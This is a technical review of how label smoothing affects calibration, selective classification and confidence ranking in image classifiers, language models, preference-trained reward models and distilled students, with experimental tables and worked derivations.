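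The benefit depends on choosing the right ε. In *The Devil is in the Margin* (2021), Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. Its ECE was 3.7 percent with hard labels and 3.2 percent at ε = 0.05. At ε = 0.1, the value that had helped Müller and colleagues on ImageNet, ECE rose to 6.5 percent, and at 0.3 it reached 18 percent. Accuracy stayed between 65.0 and 65.8 percent, so an engineer who tuned ε for accuracy would not have noticed the rise in ECE.

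If smoothing works by cancelling overconfidence, a less overconfident network should need less smoothing. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) found this pattern in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*. Of the five values of ε they tried, the best was 0.01 on SVHN (an easy dataset of house-number digits), 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the best ε fell as they increased the amount of training data.

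### Better calibrated, but harder to correct

Wang and colleagues then tested the effect of smoothing the labels and also correcting the network afterwards. They trained 32-layer ResNets on the three image datasets and a small convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts sorted by topic. The table gives the average ECE over five runs, in percent.

| | Hard labels | Smoothed labels | Hard labels, then temperature scaling | Smoothed labels, then temperature scaling |
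|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03 | 1.84 | 0.72 | 1.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 | 2.72 | 0.95 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 | 2.27 | 1.35 | 1.37 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82 | 5.85 | 3.11 | 5.22 |

Before correction, smoothing gives better probabilities than hard labels. After correction, the hard-label networks are ahead on three datasets and level on CIFAR-100. The comparison before correction is somewhat biased towards smoothing, because Wang and colleagues chose ε by its ECE on the test data. Liu and colleagues found the same reversal on a dataset of 200 bird species, where temperature scaling reduced the hard-label network's ECE from 6.75 to 2.00 percent and the smoothed network's only from 5.16 to 3.05 percent.

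These results are compatible with those of Müller and colleagues, who never applied temperature scaling to a smoothed image classifier. Temperature scaling helps most when a network is overconfident nearly everywhere, as networks trained on hard labels usually are. Smoothing has already brought average confidence close to average accuracy, and the remaining errors are a mix of overconfidence and underconfidence. On CIFAR-10, the best temperature for the smoothed network was 0.96, which sharpens its predictions slightly. But its least confident predictions were still too confident and needed flattening, and a single temperature can't flatten some predictions while sharpening others.

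Wang and colleagues argue that smoothing destroys information about which images are hard to classify. They recorded the epoch (one pass through the training data) after which a network always classified each training image correctly, and counted images learned later as harder. Without smoothing, the top logits covered a wide range, and easy and hard images remained partly distinguishable. Smoothing squeezed the top logits into a narrow range where easy and hard images overlapped.

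ECE is a poor test of that argument, however, because it can be zero even when confidence carries no information about difficulty. Wang and colleagues also tried histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of similarly confident predictions on held-out data. Binning can correct both overconfidence and underconfidence, and it brought the smoothed networks' ECE close to that of the others on three of the four datasets (on SVHN, for example, 0.70 percent against 0.68 percent). Testing whether smoothing loses information about errors requires a measure of discrimination, or how well confidence ranks correct predictions above incorrect ones.

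### Rejecting the least confident predictions

In selective classification, a system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is its error rate on those cases. Only the ranking of the confidences matters, not their absolute level.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reported in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for failure prediction. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended the finding to confidence estimation more broadly in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*. Label smoothing was one of the harmful methods, but they tested it at a single strength and only on convolutional networks.

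In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained a 50-layer ResNet and a small vision transformer (ViT) on ImageNet, and DeepLabV3+, a network that labels every pixel of an image, on the street scenes of Cityscapes. To isolate the effect of label smoothing, they varied only ε within each set of runs and left out popular training tricks that blend two images and their labels, since those also soften the targets.

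Smoothing made selective classification worse in all three cases, and more smoothing made it worse still. The smoothed networks were often slightly more accurate when they had to classify every input, but they soon became less accurate than the unsmoothed networks as the threshold rose and coverage fell. With error on ImageNet limited to 1 percent, every smoothed network had coverage close to zero. In one Cityscapes scene, both versions of DeepLabV3+ misclassified part of a pavement as road. The version trained on hard labels ranked those pixels as uncertain, whereas the smoothed version ranked them among its most confident predictions.

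This may explain why some public ImageNet models are very accurate but surprisingly bad at selective classification. Xia and colleagues found label smoothing in the training code of several of them, including EfficientNet, Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt. Those models differ in many other ways, so the controlled runs are much better evidence.

### Why right answers lose more confidence than wrong ones

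Label smoothing would not change an ideal learner's ranking. Xia and colleagues analyze the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit during training, and trace the damage to the ranking to examples that the network has not fitted well.

With log loss, the gradient for the logit of class k is m(k) − p(k), the model's probability minus the true one. An optimiser moves against the gradient, so it lowers the logit when the model's probability is too high. With smoothed labels the gradient becomes

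m(k) − [(1 − ε)p(k) + ε/K]

Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves the contribution of smoothing:

ε(p(k) − 1/K)

For the model's top-ranked class, p(k) is the chance that its answer is right. Smoothing therefore pushes the top logit down by ε × (p(k) − 1/K), which is larger when the answer is more likely to be right.

Two ImageNet predictions at ε = 0.1 and K = 1,000 could both have 90 percent confidence, while one has a 95 percent chance of being right and the other 30 percent.

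| Push on the top logit | Likely right | Likely wrong |
|---|---|---|
| From log loss on hard labels | up 0.050 | down 0.600 |
| Added by smoothing | down 0.095 | down 0.030 |
| Total | down 0.045 | down 0.630 |

Smoothing pushes the good prediction down about three times as hard as the bad one. The total push is still much stronger on the bad prediction, so training continues to separate the two. But the difference between the pushes shrinks from 0.650 to 0.585, exactly a tenth. The effect is modest at any one step, and we need experiments to measure how large the damage becomes, because the derivation only explains its direction.

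The argument is much the same for the single hard label that a network is actually trained on. Smoothing pushes the top class's logit down by ε(1 − 1/K), here 0.0999, if that class matches the label, and up by ε/K, or 0.0001, if it doesn't. If the network classified its whole training set correctly, this imbalance would disappear, because every top logit would receive the same push.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, reached a similar conclusion by rewriting the smoothed loss as ordinary log loss plus a penalty:

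ε × (logit of the correct class − average of all logits)

The penalty limits the top logit when the network is right, but when the network is wrong, it lowers the correct class's logit, which is already too low, and doesn't limit the wrong top logit. Zhou and colleagues separated the two effects in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Full smoothing raised accuracy from 74.2 percent to 75.9. Using only the part of the penalty that compares the correct class with lower logits gave 76.0 percent, while using only the part that compares it with higher logits reduced accuracy to 73.6. These results support this account of training, but they don't measure how well confidence ranks errors.

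Xia and colleagues checked this more directly by comparing right and wrong test predictions with the same top probability. The two groups had similar top logits in networks trained on hard labels, but in networks trained with label smoothing, the wrong predictions had higher top logits, as the derivation predicts.

### Confidence on unfamiliar images

If poorly fitted examples cause the problem, unfamiliar images should make it worse. Xia and colleagues mixed their 40,000 ImageNet test photographs with 50,889 images from ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same 1,000 classes. The networks had been trained only on photographs. The table gives each network's error rate on the 10 percent of the mixture, about 9,100 images, for which its confidence was highest.

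| | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, sketches | ViT, photographs | ViT, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 1.2% | 6.4% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| ε = 0.1 | 2.3% | 17.8% | 1.9% | 11.9% |
| ε = 0.2 | 3.3% | 24.1% | 2.5% | 13.9% |
| ε = 0.3 | 3.8% | 27.4% | 3.3% | 20.0% |

The smoothed networks also accepted more sketches. The ResNet trained on hard labels accepted 1,148 sketches and got 74 wrong. At ε = 0.1 it accepted 1,666 and got 296 wrong, and at ε = 0.3 it accepted 2,362 and got 647 wrong. But smoothing lowered the ResNet's error rate on the whole mixture. Someone who compared only overall accuracy would have preferred the smoothed network, although its most confident answers contained several times as many mistakes.

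Label smoothing lowers a network's average confidence, but this does not make the network more cautious when the threshold is set to accept a fixed share of cases, because the threshold drops with the average. Smoothing still damages the ranking of cases by confidence.

### Recovering the ranking from the logits

Xia and colleagues repaired most of this damage without retraining. They used logit normalisation, which Cattelan and Silva had introduced in 2024 without a full explanation of why it helps some networks and not others. It subtracts the average logit from each logit z(k), then divides the largest result by the overall size of the list:

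score = max z(k) / (Σ |z(k)|^p)^(1/p)

The score replaces the top probability as the measure of confidence. An engineer uses held-out data to choose p, an exponent between 1 and 8.

Suppose a ten-class network's two highest logits are 8 and 6 on one image and 10 and 8 on another. On each image, the other eight logits are equal and the average of all ten is zero. The two highest logits differ by 2 on both images, so the top probability is 88 percent for each. At p = 5, the normalised scores are 0.958 and 0.944. The second image gets the lower score because its top logit is higher, and in smoothed networks a higher top logit at the same probability is a sign of error.

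On ImageNet and Cityscapes, this brought the smoothed networks close to those trained on hard labels. It barely changed the hard-label networks, whose top logits add little information about errors once the top probability is known. So the smoothed networks still contained most of the information needed to rank their answers, but their top probabilities no longer reflected it.

That information survives even in the output distribution. Softmax discards only a constant added to every logit, which subtracting the average removes anyway. Anyone with the full list of probabilities can therefore compute the same score from their logarithms. The evidence of error is in how the network divides probability among the other classes, including very unlikely ones. The loss of information is therefore less drastic than Wang and colleagues' results suggest. They looked only at top logits, and their corrections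 after training did not use the other probabilities this way.

The repair produces a score that ranks answers but is not a probability, so reading it as a chance of being right requires a separate calibration step. The repair also failed on parts of the Cityscapes images, including one large misclassified area where the hard-label network was confident too. It can't work with only two classes, because subtracting the average always leaves two equal and opposite logits, which give every prediction the same score. A yes-or-no predictor of harm, such as the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose, therefore could not use it.

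### Smaller tests on other data

Xia and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller scale. A DenseNet, another convolutional design, showed the same damage on CIFAR-100 and the same recovery with logit normalisation, although smoothing did not improve its accuracy. On tabular customer data from a bank's marketing campaign and from online shops, small networks trained with smoothed labels were about as accurate as those trained without them, but worse at selective classification. Smoothing made a recurrent network slightly more accurate at classifying film reviews as positive or negative, but the network's confidence again separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

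These results agree in direction but give little indication of the effect's size. The tests on tabular data and film reviews used ε = 0.6, far above normal practice, which lowers the training target for a "yes" label from 100 to 70 percent. Even then, the effect was weaker on the tabular data. Xia and colleagues suspect that small networks fit such simple data well and so make few of the mistakes that cause the imbalance. Although they had cut the training data to make the task harder, they warn that the networks made too few errors for precise curves.

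*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) measures how closely a model's uncertainty follows the disagreement among people who labelled the same items. The correlation was 0.487 with hard labels and ranged from 0.446 to 0.489 across smoothing strengths. Little improvement is to be expected, because smoothing treats every item alike and can't teach a model which ones are ambiguous. Smoothing at ε = 0.3 brought predictions closer to the annotators' distribution on the most disputed third of items, reducing the KL divergence from 0.299 to about 0.177. On the least disputed third, it increased the divergence from 0.158 to about 0.177.

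### Variants of smoothing

Several methods are designed to keep the calibration benefit of smoothing with less distortion. Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary smoothing pulls all the logits towards equality however close together they already are. Their margin-based version penalises the gap between the top logit and another logit only when it exceeds a margin, in proportion to the excess. With the margin of 6 used on CIFAR-10, the top class can be about 400 times as probable as any other before the penalty begins. A 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 had an ECE of 5.9 percent with hard labels, 2.8 percent with ordinary smoothing and 1.2 percent with the margin-based version.

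The margin-based penalty acts on the top logit whether or not the answer is right, so it should avoid the imbalance that Xia and colleagues describe. Zhou and colleagues designed MaxSup to avoid the same imbalance. It replaces the correct class's logit in the smoothing penalty with the top logit. On deliberately corrupted CIFAR-10 images, MaxSup had an ECE of 14.5 percent, compared with 15.8 percent for smoothing and 26.0 percent for hard labels. Smoothing had the lowest log loss, however. Neither the margin-based penalty paper nor the MaxSup paper tests whether its method restores selective classification.

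In *FedLAS*, Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026) vary the strength of smoothing across training examples. They estimate confidence from the total size of the activations in the network's last hidden layer, since clear images tend to produce larger ones. A small additional network determines whether high confidence increases the smoothing on that example, to counter overconfidence, or reduces it, to counter underconfidence. The strength can range from almost zero to twice its usual value. The method can be added to either ordinary or margin-based smoothing. The table gives its ECE in percent for 50-layer ResNets.

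| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 5.85 | 13.59 | 3.73 |
| Hard labels, then temperature scaling | 3.68 | 2.93 | 1.63 |
| Label smoothing | 3.59 | 5.42 | 2.56 |
| Margin-based smoothing | 1.21 | 5.00 | 1.45 |
| FedLAS with label smoothing | 1.29 | 4.29 | 1.77 |
| FedLAS with margin-based smoothing | 1.12 | 4.42 | 1.22 |

FedLAS improves on the method beneath it in every column, but temperature scaling of an ordinary network is clearly best on CIFAR-100. The large advantage on CIFAR-10 depends on the choice of ECE bins. When Bahavan and colleagues used bins with equal numbers of predictions, the best method's error there rose from 1.12 to 3.20 percent, while temperature scaling stayed at 3.67.

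Bahavan and colleagues also split the calibration error into overconfidence and underconfidence. Ordinary and margin-based smoothing reduced overconfidence but increased underconfidence, as one would expect if a fixed amount of smoothing is too little for some predictions and too much for others. Both methods also made networks worse at telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Adding FedLAS recovered part of that loss. When shown one image from CIFAR-10 and one from CIFAR-100, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave the CIFAR-10 image higher confidence 77 percent of the time with margin-based smoothing alone and 84 percent of the time with FedLAS added.

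### From images to text

The gradient derivation applies to any network with a softmax output, including a language model, so there is reason to expect damage in the same direction there, but the derivation doesn't predict how much. The image classifiers here became overconfident after dozens or hundreds of passes over their training sets, and smoothing could correct that. A language model sees most of its training text only once, so the same ε could leave it underconfident.

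Errors also mean something different in language models than in image classifiers. An ImageNet photograph usually has one correct label out of 1,000, whereas a sentence can continue in many acceptable ways, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. A wrong top token may be harmless, and a false answer may consist entirely of likely tokens. Xia and colleagues rank single predictions by their top probability, so their results don't settle whether a smoothed language model can identify its false answers. Image classifiers also produce no text, so experiments on them can't test whether smoothing changes the confidence a model states in words.

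## Experiments on label smoothing in language models

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about as many as the Llama 3 models, and ε is 0.1. When the next token is certain, an ideal learner trained on smoothed labels gives it a probability of 90 percent and every other token about 0.00008 percent.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so underconfidence about each token compounds. If smoothing lowers the probability of each certain token from 1 to 0.9, a ten-token answer gets 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, which makes the model 65 points underconfident about the whole answer. A 20-token answer gets 12 percent. The remaining probability goes to sequences with at least one random token, nearly all of which are nonsense.

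Smoothing also favours short answers. With smoothing of 0.1 over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the ideal learner gives the end-of-text token a probability of at least 0.1/128,000 at every position, including the first. It gives the correct answer, if n tokens long, a probability of about 0.9ⁿ, even when no other answer is possible. Once n reaches 134, an empty answer is more probable than the correct one.

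### Better translations, worse perplexity

The clearest evidence of compounding comes from machine translation, where label smoothing has been standard since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) and trained it with label smoothing of ε = 0.1. They reported that smoothing worsened perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss per token) but improved BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations.

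| English to German, development data | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 4.67 | 25.3 |
| ε = 0.1 | 4.92 | 25.8 |
| ε = 0.2 | 5.47 | 25.7 |

In an ideal learner, label smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers the probability of almost every token that occurs by a tenth, which raises perplexity by 11 percent. In this experiment, perplexity rose by 5 percent, probably because smoothing also reduced overfitting.

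Müller and colleagues later measured the calibration of a Transformer's next-token predictions on the same language pair. ECE was 5.6 percent with hard labels, 1.9 percent with ε = 0.1, and 1.8 percent with hard labels and a temperature of 1.13. In that test, the model predicted each token from the correct earlier tokens. Shuo Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation*, found that models trained with label smoothing were still badly miscalibrated when they generated translations themselves, predicting each token from their own earlier output.

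Translation systems usually generate text by beam search, which keeps a few of the most probable partial translations and extends each of them. Beam search compares products of token probabilities, so the bias towards short texts should affect it. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) names label smoothing as one of two causes of that preference. In *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, Liang, Wang and Cao (2022) showed that a fully optimised smoothed model has an upper limit on translation length that doesn't depend on the input. Correcting the smoothed probabilities during generation improved BLEU by up to 0.3 points with a beam of 4 and by up to 2.8 with a beam of 200, since a wider search is more likely to find the short outputs that smoothing favours. The effect on length confirms that the effect of smoothing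 compounds across tokens. These experiments don't measure how often a translation with a given total probability is right, and "right" is hard to define when a sentence has many good translations.

### Pretraining

No developer of a recent large language model appears to have reported using label smoothing in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers don't always publish their loss functions, so some may have used it. But they have less reason to use it when a model trains on most of its text only once.

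Memory was another obstacle to label smoothing, which adds every token's logit to the loss. The programs that use the least memory to compute log loss never store the full list of logits. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, compared several programs on a sequence of 8,192 tokens with a vocabulary of 256,000. A compiled PyTorch version needed 16 gigabytes with smoothing and 8 without. The most memory-efficient existing program needed 1.2 gigabytes but didn't support smoothing, so they wrote one that does, with the same memory use and almost the same speed.

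### Fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues studied label smoothing in instruction tuning, a stage that follows pretraining and is much shorter, in which a model trains on example requests and answers. They found that this stage makes models overconfident. To see whether smoothing prevents this, they fine-tuned three models on the Tulu3 instruction dataset and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

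| MMLU, after fine-tuning on Tulu3 | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, ε = 0.1 | ECE, hard labels | ECE, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 65.1% | 64.6% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 60.3% | 9.6% | 2.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | 53.3% | 53.1% | 34.1% | 2.0% |

With two more instruction datasets and two more exams, they made 27 such comparisons, and ECE fell in every one. (Mistral and Gemma have identical printed results in one of them, which looks like a copying error.) Accuracy hardly changed. The comparisons leave out temperature scaling and don't test whether smoothing harms the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, as it does in image classifiers.

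They are also weak evidence about free text. The standard MMLU code, on which Huang and colleagues based theirs, uses only the probabilities of the four option letters and rescales them to sum to 1. If the true chances are 70, 20, 10 and 0 percent, smoothing over 128,000 tokens turns them into 63, 18, 9 and 0.00008 percent, and rescaling turns these back into 70, 20, 10 and roughly 0. The test therefore removes nearly all of the distortion that smoothing causes in an ideal learner, and because each answer is a single letter, the distortion can't compound over several tokens.

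For the same reason, the smoothed target can't directly explain why Gemma's ECE fell from 34.1 to 2.0 percent. After rescaling, an ideal learner would give almost the same answers with hard or smoothed labels. Smoothing must have changed what the real network learned from limited data, presumably by keeping its logits from growing as large.

### Why smaller Llama models benefit less

The benefit of smoothing was smaller in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model than in the 8-billion one, and smaller again in the 1-billion one. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the combination of a large vocabulary and a small hidden size, D, which is the length of the list of numbers from which the model computes its logits. They show that the overall size of the logits can't exceed ρ√D, where ρ depends on the size of the output weights and hidden activations. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the most concentrated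 distribution within that limit gives its top token a probability of about

1 / (1 + V e^(−ρ√D))

If ρ is 0.3 and V is 128,000, the ceiling on confidence is 99.94 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model (hidden size 4,096), 99.2 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model (3,072), and 86 percent for the smallest model (2,048). A model that can't become very confident has less overconfidence for smoothing to remove, and smoothing can't correct underconfidence.

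This explanation has gaps. Training can increase ρ, so the ceiling isn't fixed. The ceiling also applies to the whole vocabulary, while MMLU compares only four letters. Even at the smallest hidden size, the model could put more than 99.99 percent of the probability on one of the four. Gemma2-2B has a vocabulary of 256,000 and a hidden size of only 2,304, yet it was by far the most overconfident model in the table. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's soft cap on logits, but a cap by itself would seem to make predictions less confident.

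### Languages missing from the fine-tuning data

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, extended the test to two multilingual exams built on MMLU. Fine-tuning increased confidence even in languages unlikely to appear in the instruction data, with little or no gain in accuracy. On the four-option exam, which covers 42 languages, models fine-tuned on Tulu3 had the following average ECE.

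| | Before fine-tuning | Hard labels | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 5.1% | 18.5% | 4.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.1% | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.3% | 7.3% | 3.8% |

Label smoothing reversed most of the loss of calibration from fine-tuning, though the Mistral and Llama models were still slightly worse calibrated than before. It helped much less on the other exam, which covers 29 languages and has up to ten options per question. The Llama model's ECE on that exam fell only from 16.3 to 14.8 percent.

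The averages also obscure at least one case where smoothing clearly made calibration worse. For Mistral-7B trained on Alpaca, another instruction dataset, the multilingual study reported an ECE in Amharic of 14.4 percent with hard labels, 20.4 percent at ε = 0.1 and 32.1 percent at ε = 0.2. Accuracy stayed near 25 percent, the level of guessing, while the model's answers became more concentrated. Smoothing therefore made the model more overconfident, the opposite of its usual effect. In Arabic, with the same model and dataset, smoothing lowered ECE from 33.1 to 17.6 percent, although accuracy also fell by three points at ε = 0.2.

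### Smoothing only what the model already knows

Overconfidence after fine-tuning may come mainly from examples that teach the model nothing new. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sorted training questions by whether a model could already answer them, then fine-tuned Llama3-8B on equal-sized sets ranging from all unknown to all known. Calibration got worse as the share of known questions rose. When the model trained on known questions, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps but its confidence kept rising. When it trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together.

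They therefore smoothed the labels only for examples on which the model's log loss was already low. In their tests, unlike those of Huang and colleagues, smoothing every example reduced accuracy, which they attribute to the unknown examples. (In 2024, Wang et al. also varied the strength of smoothing by example in *Uncertainty Aware Learning for Language Model Alignment*, but they reported gains in answer quality, not calibration.) The table shows the results of selective smoothing with Llama3-8B on five question sets. The last column shows the ECE that a model of the same accuracy would have if it gave every answer a probability of 90 percent.

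| | ECE, hard labels | ECE, hard labels, then temperature scaling | ECE, selective smoothing | Accuracy, selective smoothing | ECE at a constant 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 11.2% | 9.9% | 2.5% | 85.6% | 4.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.5% | 12.3% | 4.8% | 81.6% | 8.4% |
| Winogrande, small | 20.5% | 15.4% | 8.9% | 80.1% | 9.9% |
| Winogrande, medium | 14.8% | 11.5% | 4.1% | 84.5% | 5.5% |
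| BoolQ | 9.5% | 7.7% | 2.0% | 90.2% | 0.2% |

Smoothing easily beats temperature scaling here, whereas in image classifiers temperature scaling was usually at least as good. It also beat an average of three separately fine-tuned models on all five sets. But part of the advantage may be a coincidence. Wang, Shi and colleagues use the probability of the first output token as the confidence, and ε = 0.1 trains a model to give answers it knows a probability of about 90 percent, which is close to its accuracy. The smoothed model's ECE is lowest where accuracy is nearest 90 percent and rises steadily as accuracy falls below that. Calibration is poor on harder questions. After selective smoothing on OpenBookQA, Llama2-13B got 64 percent of psychology questions right and had an ECE of 21 percent.

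The temperature-scaling results also look weak. A single temperature can lower a uniformly overconfident model's average confidence to match its accuracy, so an ECE of 9.9 percent on familiar questions suggests a poorly chosen temperature. Smoothing's advantage is more convincing when the task changes. After training on HotpotQA, a set of questions with free-text answers, Llama3-8B had an ECE of 12.7 percent on OpenBookQA. Applying the temperature chosen on HotpotQA raised it to 40.7 percent, while selective smoothing reduced it to 5.4 percent.

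For free-text answers, Wang, Shi and colleagues define confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This puts long and short answers on the same scale, but it hides how uncertainty compounds across tokens. If smoothing lowers the probability of each token in a ten-token answer from 100 to 90 percent, the answer's confidence is 90 percent by this measure, although the model would generate it only about 35 percent of the time.

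### Temperature scaling after fine-tuning

In a more careful comparison, temperature scaling did better than label smoothing, and it is the simpler method. For *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on five tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic, using 32 to 2,464 examples. They computed the probability of each class name as a product over its tokens, then rescaled the products to sum to 1. Their main measure was log loss, which, unlike ECE, also penalises poor discrimination.

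Label smoothing consistently improved log loss but often made the error rate slightly worse. No single strength worked best across tasks and amounts of data, so an engineer would have to fine-tune the model repeatedly to find the right one. Ordinary fine-tuning followed by temperature scaling did as well or better on log loss in every case, with an error rate comparable to the best.

When data is scarce, Estienne and colleagues fine-tune one model on 70 percent of the examples and choose the temperature on the other 30 percent. They then fine-tune a second model on all the examples and apply the same temperature to it. Choosing the temperature on the examples used for fine-tuning has no effect, because the model already looks well calibrated on them.

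A 1-billion-parameter Llama model needed a temperature above 1, which also shows that it can become overconfident, at least when it trains on few examples. Model size alone therefore doesn't determine whether there is overconfidence for label smoothing to correct.

Label smoothing also favors shorter class names, because it lowers the probability of each correct token. Suppose a one-token name and a three-token name are equally likely, and their first tokens differ. At ε = 0.1, an ideal learner gives the shorter name a probability of 0.45 and the longer one 0.45 × 0.9², or about 0.36. After rescaling to sum to 1, these become 55 and 45 percent. Rescaling removes the reduction only when all the answers have the same length.

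### Smoothing human preferences

Developers also smooth labels when they train on human feedback, but there the probability concerns which of two answers a person prefers. A reward model gives each answer a score, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual way to turn scores into probabilities, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

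A reward model trained on hard labels can always lower its training loss by widening the gap between its scores for the preferred and rejected answers. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) recommends label smoothing to penalise this overconfidence and limit the effect of wrong labels. If the target for the preferred answer is 90 percent, the best gap is ln 9, or about 2.2, and widening it further raises the loss. Smoothing therefore makes the reward model less confident, and underconfident if the labels were right. Because there are only two outcomes, the effect isn't diluted across a large vocabulary.

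Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Its implied score for an answer is β times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become than under a fixed reference model. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, assumes that a share δ of the labels point the wrong way. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) gives its loss as

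(1 − δ) × loss for the label as given + δ × loss for the reversed label

This is label smoothing with ε = 2δ, because half of the uniform share goes to the preferred answer. It limits how far training can shift the relative probability of two answers, but with δ = 0.1 and β = 0.1 the limit is still a factor of 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion.

Conservative DPO makes the model less confident, but it doesn't correct for the wrong labels. If a tenth of the labels are reversed, the data already understate how strongly people agree, and smoothing understates it again. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) derives the conservative loss as an upper bound on a different loss that models the noise properly, and proposes a correction that subtracts the reversed-label term. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss as

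[(1 − δ) × loss for the label as given − δ × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2δ)

| | Everyone prefers A | 70 percent prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| Labels favouring A, after a tenth are reversed | 90% | 66% |
| Best prediction under conservative DPO | 82% | 63% |
| Best prediction under robust DPO | 100% | 70% |

Robust DPO gives the right answer on average over many labels, like the backward correction that made CIFAR-100 networks more overconfident, and it carries the same risk of overconfidence. When each pair of answers has only one label, the subtracted term in the loss rewards an ever wider gap in favour of that label, even if the label is wrong.

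Another option is to use more informative targets. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) estimates the preference rate for each pair, for example from the votes of several raters, so a 7-to-3 split gets a different target from a unanimous vote. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu et al., 2024) reports that reward models get worse after one pass through the data, and gradually replaces the hard labels with the model's own predictions. This method is closer to self-distillation than to uniform smoothing, and it can repeat the model's errors. *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024) repeatedly adjusts the smoothing strength using the labels and the model's forecasts, and shows that the best strength depends on confidence.

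Huang, Sharma and Mao report competitive performance on alignment tasks, but this doesn't show that the preference probabilities are calibrated. Smoothing both labels equally doesn't change which answer an ideal reward model ranks higher, so its rankings can be good while its probabilities understate how strongly people agree.

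## Experiments on distillation in classifiers

In theory, a student with enough data and capacity learns its teacher's probabilities, mistakes included, but real classifiers copy them much less exactly. A student can have almost the same overall calibration as its teacher and still disagree with it on many individual inputs.

### How closely students match their teachers

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured how often teacher and student choose the same class on test data, and the average KL divergence between their distributions. The students were trained only on the teacher's outputs, so hard labels could not cause a mismatch. Distillation worked well on an easy task. After training on several hundred thousand handwritten characters, a small digit classifier agreed with a teacher with the same architecture on over 99 percent of test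 images.

Larger networks fell well short of that. In the table below, each student has the same architecture as its teacher's networks, and a teacher with five networks averages the probabilities they produce.

| | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one network | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% | 0.217 |
| ImageNet, five networks | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 0.142 |
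| Film reviews, one network | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% | 0.124 |
| Film reviews, five networks | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% | 0.052 |

The student's divergence from the single ImageNet teacher was 0.217. If the teacher's probabilities were true, this would raise the student's log loss above the teacher's by as much as giving every outcome that occurred a fifth less probability than the teacher did. The agreement figures also make distillation look better than it is, because two fairly accurate models agree whenever both are right. As a control, Stanton and colleagues trained students on a different, independently trained teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own students did.

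Lack of capacity can't be the main cause, since a student with its teacher's architecture could represent the teacher exactly. Making students deeper raised agreement by only two or three points. More data also helped a little, but agreement on CIFAR-100 stayed below 80 percent even with 50,000 extra synthetic images.

The students did not match their teachers even on the images they trained on. A 20-layer ResNet agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on 79 percent of its training images after 300 epochs, and on 83 percent after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started students from a blend of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's share was a quarter or less, the trained student still often disagreed with the teacher. At 37.5 percent, agreement rose to nearly 100 percent. So weights that match the teacher exist, but the optimiser doesn't find them from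 an ordinary starting point.

It is less clear whether this failure affects accuracy. When Stanton and colleagues distilled a CIFAR-100 network into a copy of itself, students that matched the teacher better were less accurate. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found the opposite on smaller datasets, where students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more from distillation. Agreement still never reached 100 percent, which confirms the earlier finding that students don't match their teachers exactly.

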